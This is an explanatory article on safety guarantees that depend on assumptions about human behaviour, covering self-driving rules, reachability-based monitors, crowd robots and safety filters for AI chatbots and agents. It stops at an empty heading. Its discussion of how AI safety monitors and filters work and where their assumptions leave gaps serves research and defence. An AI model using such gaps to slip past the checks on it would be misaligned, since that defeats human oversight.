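# Safety guarantees that depend on assumptions about how humans will respond

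## What does it mean for a safety guarantee to depend on how people respond?

A safety guarantee is a proved or quantified claim that a system will not cause a stated harm, or will cause it only with a small probability. Engineers have produced such guarantees for aircraft controllers and for the small programs at the core of an operating system, and researchers now want them for self-driving cars, robots and general-purpose AI. Most of these newer systems work among people, so the outcome depends partly on what those people do, and any proof about it must assume something about their behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, the conclusion can be false even when the proof contains no mistakes.

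Driving is one example. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written on behalf of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, bases its rules for an automated car on a definition of blame. If the car hits a pedestrian, it is to blame unless it was standing still, the pedestrian ran into its side while it had almost no sideways speed towards them, or the pedestrian was moving faster than a set speed, v_limit, when the car first saw them or at any time afterwards.

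The theorem is that a car never has an accident for which it is to blame if it starts in a safe state and follows two rules. A safe state is one from which emergency braking would avoid any such accident. At each moment, the car may issue only a command that leads to another safe state, whatever other road users do within reasonable limits. If no such command exists, it brakes. The proof is by induction. The car starts safe, and each permitted command keeps it safe. If no command is permitted, braking still avoids an accident for which the car is to blame, because the last state was safe.

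The paper leaves the value of v_limit to discussion with regulators, so the numbers in this example are invented. The limit is 2 metres per second, a very brisk walk, and a parked van hides pedestrians until they are 3 metres from the car's path. Anyone who keeps to the limit needs at least 1.5 seconds to get in front of the car. A car that reacts in half a second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that time from 22 km/h, so it may pass the van at that speed. Now a child runs out at 4 metres per second. The child is in the car's path after 0.75 seconds, when the car has braked for only a quarter of a second and is still doing 16 km/h. If the car hits the child, the theorem still holds, because the child was over the limit and the car is therefore not to blame. But a buyer might have taken the theorem to mean that this car does not hit pedestrians, and that is false.

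People easily slip from one sentence to the other. The blog post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* at first stated that cars under these rules would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong. A commenter objected that real pedestrians do not follow the rules, and that the proof holds in "an extremely simplified toy world". The author changed "have" to "cause", listed conditions (no pedestrians jumping out away from a crossing, no meteors), and added the bracketed words to the title. The author argued that nobody expects a human driver to avoid every person who leaps out from behind an obstacle. That seems right as a standard of fault, but it gives no figure for how many people the car will hit, which depends on how many leap out.

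Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable if the car is to drive at all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway with other cars on every side. It cannot ensure that none of them will swerve into it, and a rule against ever being in that position would in effect keep it off the road.

### The general form

A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does, given what it has sensed so far. Write π for the policy and M for the human model, the set of behaviours that the proof allows for. A conditional guarantee then has this form:

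If people's behaviour lies within M, and the system follows π, then P(harm) ≤ δ.

In the driving theorem, "harm" means an accident the car is to blame for, and δ is zero. The whole statement is mathematical, so a proof can settle it. Applying it to an actual street also requires assuming that the people there behave as M describes. No proof can establish this human-response assumption. A mismatch between M and real behaviour is a misspecification.

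A safety guarantee weakens the more often people depart from its assumptions about them. Suppose that in a given hour people's behaviour falls outside M with probability at most η. In the worst case every such departure ends in harm, so P(harm) ≤ δ + η. Let δ be one in a billion per hour, the fatality rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take as their target, and let η be one in a thousand. The bound is then about one in a thousand, and proving a smaller δ would barely lower it. This bound may greatly overstate the risk, since most behaviour outside M causes no harm, but showing this takes evidence from outside the proof.

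*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar calculation for a system that acts repeatedly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

Testing is slow, and it does not remove the assumption either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that confirming their target from road data would take about thirty billion miles, and as many again after every change to the software. A million miles without a test driver stepping in suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. Once drivers get used to automated cars, they may start to drive more aggressively around them.

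A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A conditional guarantee can supply one step of that argument, but the step from M to real people needs separate support. Developers of the most advanced AI systems face the same gap when they write safety cases.

### Three roles for people

In the guarantee, the pedestrian is someone who must not be hurt. Assumptions about a person in this role are mostly physical assumptions about where they can be and how soon they can get there.

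Other guarantees rely on people to supply the system's goal, which it may infer from their choices or ratings. One such proposal, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, treats the human and the machine as players in a game in the mathematical sense, where each party's result depends on every party's choices. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it, so the machine has to learn from the human. Any proof that the machine benefits the human must then assume something about how a person's behaviour relates to what that person wants. If the assumption is wrong, the machine may competently pursue a goal that nobody holds. This error is harder to find than a wrong guess about walking speed because there is no crash to reveal it.

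Finally, some guarantees rely on a person, such as a safety driver or an operator with an off switch, to stop the system. They assume that this person is paying attention and will act in time. Suppose a car gets into a dangerous state once in 10,000 hours. With a supervisor who catches 99% of these cases, harm occurs once in a million hours, but the same car causes harm once in 20,000 hours if the supervisor catches only half.

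One person can have more than one of these roles. The driver of a partly automated car may be injured by it, may have chosen its driving style, and has to take over when it fails. In proofs that a machine will let a person switch it off, the person has two of the roles, because the proofs depend on what the machine infers about its goal when the person reaches for the switch.

### Human models, from the weakest assumption to the strongest

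The weakest assumption is that people may do anything physically possible. M then contains every movement a body can make, and a proof over M is a worst-case guarantee. The general theory in *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) makes an assumption close to this one. In model predictive control (MPC), the car repeatedly replans a short stretch of driving, and the guarantee requires the car's predictions to include everywhere other road users could go.

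The next assumption is that people behave reasonably. The v_limit rule makes this assumption, as does the pedestrian model in the same MPC paper, which draws on the positions of pavements and crossings because its designers expect people to use them. Whether such a model still avoids every underestimate depends on how it allows for people who cross the road away from a crossing.

A third option is a probability distribution learned from data. In *Anticipatory Navigation in Crowds by Probabilistic Prediction of Pedestrian Future Movements* (2020), a robot counts a movement as a collision if the probability of coming too close to any pedestrian exceeds a threshold ε at any moment. The robot can therefore take a path on which a collision is possible but unlikely, which a worst-case proof would forbid. But the safety guarantee then depends on the predicted frequencies being right. If more pedestrians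 turn left than the data suggested, the distribution is wrong, whereas a set of allowed movements is wrong only if someone leaves the set.

Stronger again is the assumption that people are noisily rational: they choose better options more often than worse ones, at rates that follow a particular formula. If option a has value V(a) to the person, then

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b. The number β sets how reliable the person is, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Take two options with values 1 and 0. The probability of choosing the better one is e^β / (e^β + 1), which gives 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. The person picks the worse option about 27 times in a hundred at the lower value and about 7 times in a thousand at the higher. A designer who assumes β = 5 when the truth is β = 1 has thus underestimated mistakes by a factor of forty.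 Inference suffers too. Suppose a machine knows that one option is worth 1 and the other 0, has no idea which is which, and sees the person choose once. It should be 99.3% confident that the chosen option is the better one if β is 5, and only 73% confident if β is 1. (β also depends on the scale of the values: doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β.)

At β = 0, every option is equally likely to be chosen. As β grows without limit, mistakes vanish, leaving perfect rationality, the strongest assumption of the five. Engineers do assume rationality, at least in name. *A Computationally Efficient Model for Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2018) combines a road map with the assumption of "a rational pedestrian behavior" to predict movements a few seconds ahead, using little enough computation to run on a car's onboard computer.

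These five are not strictly nested. For example, a learned distribution may give some weight to a sprint across the road that a rule about reasonable behaviour excludes. But their order reflects how much a designer has to get right. A noisily rational model needs the correct list of options, the values the person attaches to them, and a β. It also assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, according to the exponential. A pedestrian who has not seen the car can violate that model's assumptions while walking well below v_limit.

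Designers accept the extra risk because weak assumptions about people restrict the system so much. If v_limit in the parked van example is raised to 10 metres per second, close to the fastest that anyone can run, a hidden sprinter can cover the 3 metres in 0.3 seconds. That is before the car has reacted, so no forward speed satisfies the rule. To keep driving at 22 km/h, the car would need 15 metres of clear space between its path and every possible hiding place, which few city streets have. When v_limit was a brisk walk, 3 metres was enough. If the designer assumes that nobody steps out, the van does not restrict the car's speed.

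### Guaranteed safe AI and its assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend conditional guarantees to AI in general, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system's policy against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure that outsiders can audit.

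The world model includes people wherever their behaviour affects the outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human beings that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, and they note that a model so accurate would itself be a general AI. They propose listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, without saying how likely each one is. This set is again M, and the verifier checks the specification against every behaviour in it. The specification also depends on people, since somebody has to decide what is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many of the methods for learning this from human choices are highly sensitive to what they assume about the chooser.

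Critics have questioned how well formal models can match the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, commented under *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* that safety in an open world cannot be proved. He suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how much researchers shrink the assumptions.

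The proponents accept the premise. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Nora Ammann adds, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that a model can be correct without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that can happen. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without anyone knowing the temperature. Ammann would also have a monitor compare events with the model while the system runs, and hand control to a more cautious backup when they diverge. One critic, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, objects that such a monitor would be pointless if anyone believed in the guarantee. That seems unfair to a conditional guarantee, because the monitor checks whether the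 condition holds. But a monitor helps only if its warning leaves enough time to respond. In the case of the running child, it would detect the failed assumption only three quarters of a second before the child reached the car's path.

The reply answers the general complaint about models well, but it is much weaker when the uncertain part of the model is a particular person. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely concedes this, saying that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual actions which do not average out. Individual choices average out in the electricity demand of a million households, but not in the movements of one pedestrian. One commenter asked how anyone would build a model of human psychology that leaves nothing out. Another suggested that people might be safe from manipulation by any message shorter than N bits, but admitted that nobody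 knows a good value for N.

Faster proving will not close this gap. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British government research programme that grew out of these ideas, Ammann expects AI to verify systems at a far larger scale, and observes that trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is starting with cybersecurity, where much of the world model is code, but even there, safety depends partly on how people respond. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* notes that software with no technical flaws offers no protection against an attacker who deceives the person using it.

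## Can a system be made safe whatever people do?

A designer who distrusts every prediction of human behaviour can plan for the worst instead. The designer models the person as an opponent in a game, who tries to cause an accident while the machine tries to prevent it. A machine that wins against such an opponent is also safe around anyone who is careless, confused or drunk, as long as they can do nothing that the opponent could not.

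### The game and its losing positions

The standard method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduces it with an example of two aircraft. The state x lists the quantities that the analysis tracks, such as positions and speeds. The unsafe set contains the states that already count as failures, here those in which the aircraft are within five miles of each other horizontally. At each moment one aircraft makes a move u and the other makes a move w, both within fixed limits, and the state changes according to a known law, dx/dt = f(x, u, w).

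Staying out of the unsafe set for now is not enough. A car one metre from a wall at 100 km/h has hit nothing yet, but no braking can save it. The analysis therefore works backwards from the unsafe set to find every state from which the opponent can force a failure within a time horizon T, whatever the controller does. These states make up the backward reachable tube. To compute it, let ℓ(x) be the distance from x to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it, and define

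V(x) = max over the controller's policies, min over the person's behaviour, of the smallest ℓ reached by time T.

V(x) is the margin that the controller can guarantee against the worst opponent. The tube consists of the states where V(x) is negative.

Unlike real people, the opponent in the game sees each of the controller's moves as it happens and can respond at once, though it cannot foresee them. Bansal and colleagues explain that a person could still produce the worst case without reacting to the controller, by happening to take the action that is worst given the controller's move.

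An invented example is simple enough to solve by hand. A delivery robot rolls along a corridor towards a person, and failure means touching the person while the robot is still moving. The robot is doing 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, so it stops in one second and 0.75 metres. In that second, a person who walks at up to 2 metres per second can come 2 metres closer. At this speed, every gap below 2.75 metres therefore lies in the tube. For a gap g, robot speed v, braking rate c and top walking speed s, the guaranteed margin is

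V = g − v²/(2c) − s × v/c.

A safety monitor can use V without any information about how the robot plans its route. At each step, it computes the state that the planned action would lead to. If V would stay at zero or above, the robot takes that action. Otherwise the monitor substitutes the action that keeps V highest, which in the corridor is full braking. The substitution always comes in time, because from any state outside the tube, some action keeps the system outside it whatever the person does. The proof therefore covers any planner, including a neural network that nobody can verify.

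### What the worst case still assumes

A safety monitor that brakes a robot to avoid hitting someone relies on an assumption about the person's top speed. If the monitor assumes 2 metres per second and someone runs at the robot at 4, the robot starts braking at a gap of 2.75 metres instead of the 4.75 it needed, and is still moving at about 0.7 metres per second on contact. Worst-case analysis of aircraft similarly assumes limits on each plane's thrust and on the angle of its wings to the airflow. Engineers list such limits in the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system should be safe.

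The calculation also assumes that the sensors measure the state accurately and that f describes the machine correctly. If the sensors overstate the gap by half a metre, the monitor brakes half a metre too late. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, the robot needs two seconds and 1.5 metres to stop. The person can cover 4 metres in that time, so the tube grows from 2.75 metres to 5.5.

Finally, someone has to compute V. The usual method divides the range of every variable into steps and solves the game at each point of the grid. With 100 steps per variable, the corridor's two variables need 10,000 points. Two cars, each described by four variables (two position coordinates, speed and heading), need 10^16 points. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that this growth limits the method to systems with few variables. Researchers can split some problems into smaller ones or train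 a neural network to approximate V, but a monitor that uses an approximate V needs separate evidence that the errors are small.

### The frozen robot

A robot that must allow for a wider range of human movement has less room to move, as with the car passing the parked van. If the corridor robot must allow for a sprinter at 10 metres per second, its tube at normal speed reaches 10.75 metres. With someone standing one metre away, the monitor would limit the robot to about 15 centimetres per second.

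The problem is worse in crowds, where a robot can run into what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) gives the original definition from 2010, in which the surroundings get so complex that the planner finds no path it counts as safe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. A rough calculation shows how soon this can happen. Someone who may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second could be anywhere in a circle of 12.6 square metres after one second. If there is one person per 5 square metres, an average spot on the floor is within one second's reach of two or three people, so a planner that treats all of those circles as forbidden has almost nowhere to go.

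Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which robots stopped completely only when crowd density reached 0.55 people per square metre. Performance became about three times worse between 0.2 and 0.55, so a robot can be too cautious to be useful well before it stops.

Predicting each person's movements better does not by itself stop a robot from freezing. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly, when it has no model of how people cooperate with it. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a doorway wide enough for both a robot and a pedestrian. The robot predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight through the middle, so it makes a needless detour, although a real pedestrian would probably move over a little. To drive through, however, the robot has to count on the pedestrian moving over,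 so the safety guarantee then depends on what the pedestrian does.

Other researchers try to keep robots out of such situations. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will block a robot in and steers the robot around that area. In difficult scenarios, this reduced the rate of freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. This result is measured performance rather than a worst-case proof.

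Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a motorway. People who learn that a machine always gives way may take advantage of it.

### From corridors to conversations

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, apply the same game to AI systems that talk to people. They define safety as continuing to meet a person's critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot says to put the food in a bowl, nothing bad has happened yet, but the child may pick a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. A safe answer would specify a microwave-safe bowl. Telling the child to use any bowl is like letting the car get within one metre of the wall, except that whether harm follows depends on the child.

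In the corridor, the state was a gap and a speed. Here it is z, the AI's own internal representation of the conversation and of what it has inferred about the person. The failure set F contains the representations in which the AI judges that a critical need may have been violated. A bound A(z) lists everything that the person might plausibly say or do next. The safe set is then:

all z from which some AI policy keeps the interaction out of F at every later time, for every sequence of human actions within A(z).

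It is the counterpart of the region outside the tube, and the same max-min calculation defines it. Bajcsy and Fisac put a three-part safety filter around the AI. A fallback policy is designed only to avoid failure. A monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the person safe after the AI's proposed output. If not, an intervention rule replaces that output with a safer one.

They prove that if the conversation starts in a state the monitor correctly judges safe, it never enters F, whatever the AI is trying to do and whatever the person does within A(z). The theorem still holds if the fallback is poor, but recovery is then possible from a smaller set of states, so the filter has to intervene more often.

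The result depends almost entirely on which actions A(z) includes. In the corridor, the designer could rely on the mechanics of the human body, but no comparable limit applies to what people may do after reading a sentence. If A(z) included every possible action, the child might microwave a metal bowl after any answer, even a clear warning, and the safe set would be empty. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore let designers exclude reckless behaviour, such as taking a harmful action while knowing its consequences. That seems reasonable for an adult who has read the warning, but the AI has to judge from z whether this person has understood it.

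Bajcsy and Fisac suggest building the bound with another learned model, for instance by asking a large language model for many different replies that a person might give. These replies cover a richer range of behaviour than anyone could write by hand, but they are only a sample and may leave gaps. A reply that the model gives once in a thousand attempts has a 37% chance of not appearing in a thousand samples, and a reply that only real people would think of may never appear. The failure set may also have gaps, because it contains only the harms that the AI recognises. As anecdotal evidence that models can recognise harm, Bajcsy and Fisac show GPT-4 spotting possible dangers in a conversation about making popcorn.

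They acknowledge that learned components will probably limit such systems to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leaves room for very rare disasters. But they see one advantage in worst-case reasoning. The filter has to predict only which replies are possible, not which are likely, and they expect such predictions to be harder to exploit for manipulating people.

A follow-up shows how hard it is to keep the worst-case guarantee in practice. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained filters of this kind for AI agents in simulations of driving, online shopping and advice to drivers. The filters detected dangerous actions more accurately than filters that classify text, without making the agents worse at their tasks. They also offered a safer action, whereas existing filters usually just refuse, which would not stop a car heading for an obstacle.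 But the paper's main definition of the safe set drops the condition "for every sequence of human actions". A driver who follows or ignores the AI's advice is part of the simulation the filter learns from, so the result depends on the simulated drivers resembling real ones.

### Protecting only against reasonable behaviour

For road vehicles, designers usually drop the assumption of an unrestricted opponent explicitly. They keep the game but assume that the other players behave only in ways a careful driver would allow for. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the system of rules by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that gives the pedestrian speed limit v_limit, bases this assumption on the legal duty of care. Its principles include "right of way is given, not taken" and rules against hitting the car in front and cutting in recklessly. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes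 these principles as contracts that each vehicle must keep and may assume the others keep.

The rule about the car in front requires a safe following distance. Two cars are driving in the same direction in one lane, the rear car at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, and neither reverses. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, at a rate b_f. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, accelerating at up to a rate a in the meantime. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_r, which is gentler than b_f.

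During the response time the rear car covers v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a × ρ. Braking from that speed takes another (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2b_r). The front car stops after v_f² / (2b_f). The rear car must have room for its own stopping distance minus the front car's:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

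In this example, both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at 8 at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers 31 metres and reaches 32 metres per second before it starts to brake, then covers another 128 metres while braking. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the safe distance is 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

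If the front driver can in fact brake at 10 metres per second squared, the front car stops in 45 metres and the safe distance is 114 metres. A car that keeps exactly 102.75 metres follows the rule but is no longer guaranteed to avoid a collision. In the worst case, it would hit the stationary front car at about 34 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the proof does not hold when the front car brakes harder than assumed, and that the car behind cannot know how good the other car's brakes are.

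The cars may still avoid a crash when the guarantee is lost, because the formula is also based on pessimistic assumptions about the rear car. If that car holds its speed during the response second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs only 41.25 metres behind a front car that brakes at 10 m/s², so the 102.75-metre gap would be more than enough. But this depends on good road conditions and on the rear car doing better than its own rule requires, neither of which is guaranteed by the theorem.

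The designer could avoid the problem by setting b_f to infinity, which treats every car ahead as if it could stop instantly. The safe distance is then 159 metres, more than five seconds of driving, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic could not flow. Reacting faster is a better way to save space because it requires no further assumptions about the other driver. With b_f at 8, cutting the response time to 0.3 seconds reduces the distance from 102.75 metres to about 70.

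Hasuo shows how to turn the rule into a safety monitor. A complex controller drives until the gap is about to fall below the safe distance, then a much simpler controller takes over and brakes. The distance d thus plays the same role as the edge of the backward reachable tube, with an opponent who can brake no harder than b_f.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) goes further and checks the proof for this direction of travel with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. This protects well against mistakes in the algebra, but it takes b_f as given. Another line of work computes everywhere that other road users could go, excluding movements that would make them solely responsible for an accident. Both approaches can guarantee that a car will not cause a collision in the next one or two seconds, according to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible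 Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018).

### Who chooses the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers in these assumptions. As of January 2022, the engineering body IEEE (2022) had found only two such assumptions in regulation. One is a German rule under which an automated car may assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Under that rule, the figure of 8 in the example would be too low.

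IEEE published its own standard, IEEE 2846-2022, in April 2022. For each of a set of common driving situations, it lists the aspects of other road users' behaviour that a developer must make assumptions about. When a car follows another road user, the developer must assume a limit on how hard that user brakes. When the car passes someone alongside, the assumed limits include how fast that person moves sideways. For someone crossing the road, they include the person's speed, how quickly they change direction, and their response time. The assumptions must cover what is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

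This definition can cover a wide range of behaviour. In the studies that IEEE reviewed, pedestrians at one crossing averaged 1.5 metres per second, while the fastest runner reached 12.4, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. Both speeds are technically possible, but the definition does not settle how rare a behaviour must be before its rate stops being "credible", which is the decision that matters most for safety. The standard lists ways to check that a developer has used the required assumptions, from formal proof to tests on public roads, but it sets no pass mark for any situation.

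The 2025 amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, keeps this approach. IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice published in April 2025 (IEEE, 2025), describes how to identify the relevant situations and road users, find foreseeable values for each assumption, and update those values as a situation develops. Developers validate the chosen values by comparing the output of the safety model that uses them with their performance objectives. This can show whether a car drives acceptably with those values, but finding out whether people stay within the limits requires observing people.

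According to the scope statements from IEEE's working group, complying with the standard, its amendment or the recommended practice does not guarantee a car's overall safety in all scenarios. The standard and the amendment also exclude errors of perception and prediction.

In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data According to Assumptions*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) tried to obtain the values from real traffic. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, showing 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Their program treated each car in turn as the automated one, found the moments that matched four of the standard's situations, and recorded how the people around it moved. They then used the highest value recorded as the limit.

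For vehicles in front, the hardest braking in 328 cases was 2.01 metres per second squared, a quarter of the 8 in the worked example. Nobody on the campus had to make an emergency stop during the filming. A car that took this figure as its limit would follow far too closely. At the local speed limit of 50 km/h, with the other numbers as in the example, the worst-case calculation gives a gap of about 6 metres, compared with 34 if the front car may brake at 8. (The formula for d does not apply here, because it requires the front car to brake harder than the rear car, so the 6 metres come from tracking the two cars moment by moment.)

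Some limits were based on even less data. The one for pedestrians walking along the road ahead of a car came from three cases, and Certad and colleagues warn that it may not be representative. More video would help, but a safety proof requires a limit that people do not exceed, and the largest value in any sample shows only that they can reach at least that value.

### Assuming that people avoid danger

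Assumed limits on people's speed and braking have to hold at every moment, even when no one is in danger. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) instead allows people to do whatever they like as long as they can still be sure of avoiding an accident. It assumes that when they no longer can, they will take one of a few evasive actions, such as braking at some minimum rate while steering within a certain angle. It also assumes that people always allow for one cautious action by the robot, usually braking gradually to a stop.

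Inala and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "safety modulo fault," meaning that the robot causes no unsafe state with anyone whose behavior fits the assumptions. "Fault" here means a departure from the model, and they stress that it does not imply the person is to blame.

Their method, a form of model predictive shielding, checks the robot's planned action before every step. It works out every path the robot and the person could follow if the robot takes that action and then brakes, while the person takes any mixture of the evasive actions. If all of these paths avoid a collision and end with both at rest, the robot takes the planned action. Otherwise it brakes, which is still safe because the previous step passed the same test. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares this method with two others that also keep a backup manoeuvre ready. Unlike the designer of an RSS system, the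 designer of a shield does not have to write rules for every traffic situation, but does have to choose a sensible backup. Stopping in the middle of a junction is a bad backup, so Inala and colleagues also tested a version that clears the junction first.

In simulated merging, crossing and left turns, the shield was added to a deliberately aggressive robot driver that ignored other people and headed straight for its goal. Over 100 runs with simulated humans, the shielded robot was always safe. It was also much faster than a cautious planner designed to avoid collisions, which still had some collisions. Then 18 real people drove the human's car with a keyboard, after being told to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot. The shielded robot was still faster than the cautious planner, but somewhat less safe.

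If the theorem holds and the simulator follows the assumed dynamics, a collision means that a person did not behave as modeled, so the collisions do not show that the theorem was wrong. Inala and colleagues explain that they made the shield as aggressive as possible while still protecting the simulated humans, and that more conservative settings could have kept the real humans safe. That is plausible, but they could not have found those settings by testing with the simulated humans, because nothing went wrong in those tests. People at a keyboard also risk nothing in a crash, so they may take chances that they would avoid in a real car. Some newer monitors adjust their assumptions during use, based on how the particular person behaves.

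Inala and colleagues note that the people in this model could be noisily rational instead of planning perfectly. The theorem then holds only if a crash has a value of minus infinity, which gives it a probability of exactly zero. If a crash is merely very bad, the formula gives every plan some chance of being chosen, including plans that end in a crash.

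## What happens when people are assumed to be rational, or nearly so?

A robot car waiting to enter a busy roundabout can get in if it predicts that an oncoming driver will slow down a little. It would keep waiting if it planned for the worst the driver might do, or if its predictions ignored how the driver reacts to it. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) therefore models the driver as someone who sees the car and tries to avoid a crash.

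### The driver as follower or leader

Tian and colleagues describe the encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it. Either party can lead. If the robot pulls out decisively, the driver has to respond, and if the driver holds speed, the robot does. Let R be the value to the driver of the next few seconds, which depends on the driver's movement h and the robot's movement r. A noisily rational driver who follows chooses h with probability proportional to

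exp(β × R(h, r)),

where r is the movement the robot has committed to. A driver who leads chooses h with probability proportional to

exp(β × R(h, r*(h))),

where r*(h) is the robot's best reply to h.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing down costs the driver 1 point, holding speed costs nothing if the robot waits, and holding speed while the robot pulls out costs 5. At β = 1, a driver who is the follower responds to the robot pulling out, and slows down 98% of the time. A driver who is the leader expects the robot to wait, and holds speed 73% of the time. The same person with the same preferences will probably do opposite things depending on who goes first, so a robot that mistakes the driver's role can be badly wrong even about someone who is perfectly rational.

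### A monitor that checks how well its model fits

The monitor that Tian and colleagues built estimates both the role and β as the driver moves. It assigns a probability to each combination of the two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20). It repeatedly compares the driver's recent movements with each combination's predictions, and raises the probability of the combinations that predicted them best. It then averages the predictions, weighted by these probabilities, and discards any future path whose averaged probability is 0.001 or less.

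The remaining paths set the limits for a worst-case calculation. The monitor finds the hardest acceleration, braking and steering in any of them, and assumes that the driver may do anything within that range at any moment. From these limits it gets a new backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the worst allowed driver could force a collision. (To save time, it looks the tube up in a bank computed in advance.)

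In this method, β measures both how well the model fits and how well the person drives. Suppose that the robot in the example pulls out, treating it as certain that the driver is following and assigning equal probability to the three values of β, but the driver holds speed. That choice is practically impossible at β = 20 and has a probability of about 2% at β = 1, but 40% at β = 0.1. After this one observation, the monitor assigns a 96% probability to β = 0.1. Almost every path then counts as possible, so the monitor discards very few and the tube grows back towards its full worst-case size.

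Tian and colleagues tested the monitor on three kinds of simulated driver: a rational player of the Stackelberg game, a noisier one, and a distracted driver who ignored the robot and kept the controls constant. The table gives the override rate, the share of time the monitor overrode the planned action.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case monitor | Roundabout, confidence-aware monitor | Motorway, worst-case monitor | Motorway, confidence-aware monitor |
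|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

With the rational driver, the new monitor intervened far less often than the worst-case monitor, and the robot's driving scored about 28% higher on the roundabout and 24% higher on the motorway. The new monitor was almost as cautious as the worst-case one with the distracted driver. Neither monitor allowed a collision, but each figure comes from only 20 encounters, and 20 encounters without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

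Tian and colleagues then removed the β estimate. The monitor still inferred the driver's role but relied completely on the game model. With a distracted driver on the roundabout, the collision rate rose from zero to 25%. The override rate was only 11.3, because the monitor had ruled out the movements the driver then made. In another test, they kept the β estimate but replaced the game with a model of a driver who ignores the robot. There were no collisions, but this monitor wrongly classified cooperative drivers as unpredictable and intervened about as often as the worst-case monitor.

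No person drove against the robot in any of these tests, but Tian and colleagues replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, treating one car in each as the robot. The tubes from their method were much smaller than the full worst-case ones, but the human drivers still entered them. Even a tube computed from what the other driver actually did next was more cautious than the human drivers were. These recordings show how cautious the monitor would be, but not how people would respond to a car it controls.

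### A person who fits the model until the moment that matters

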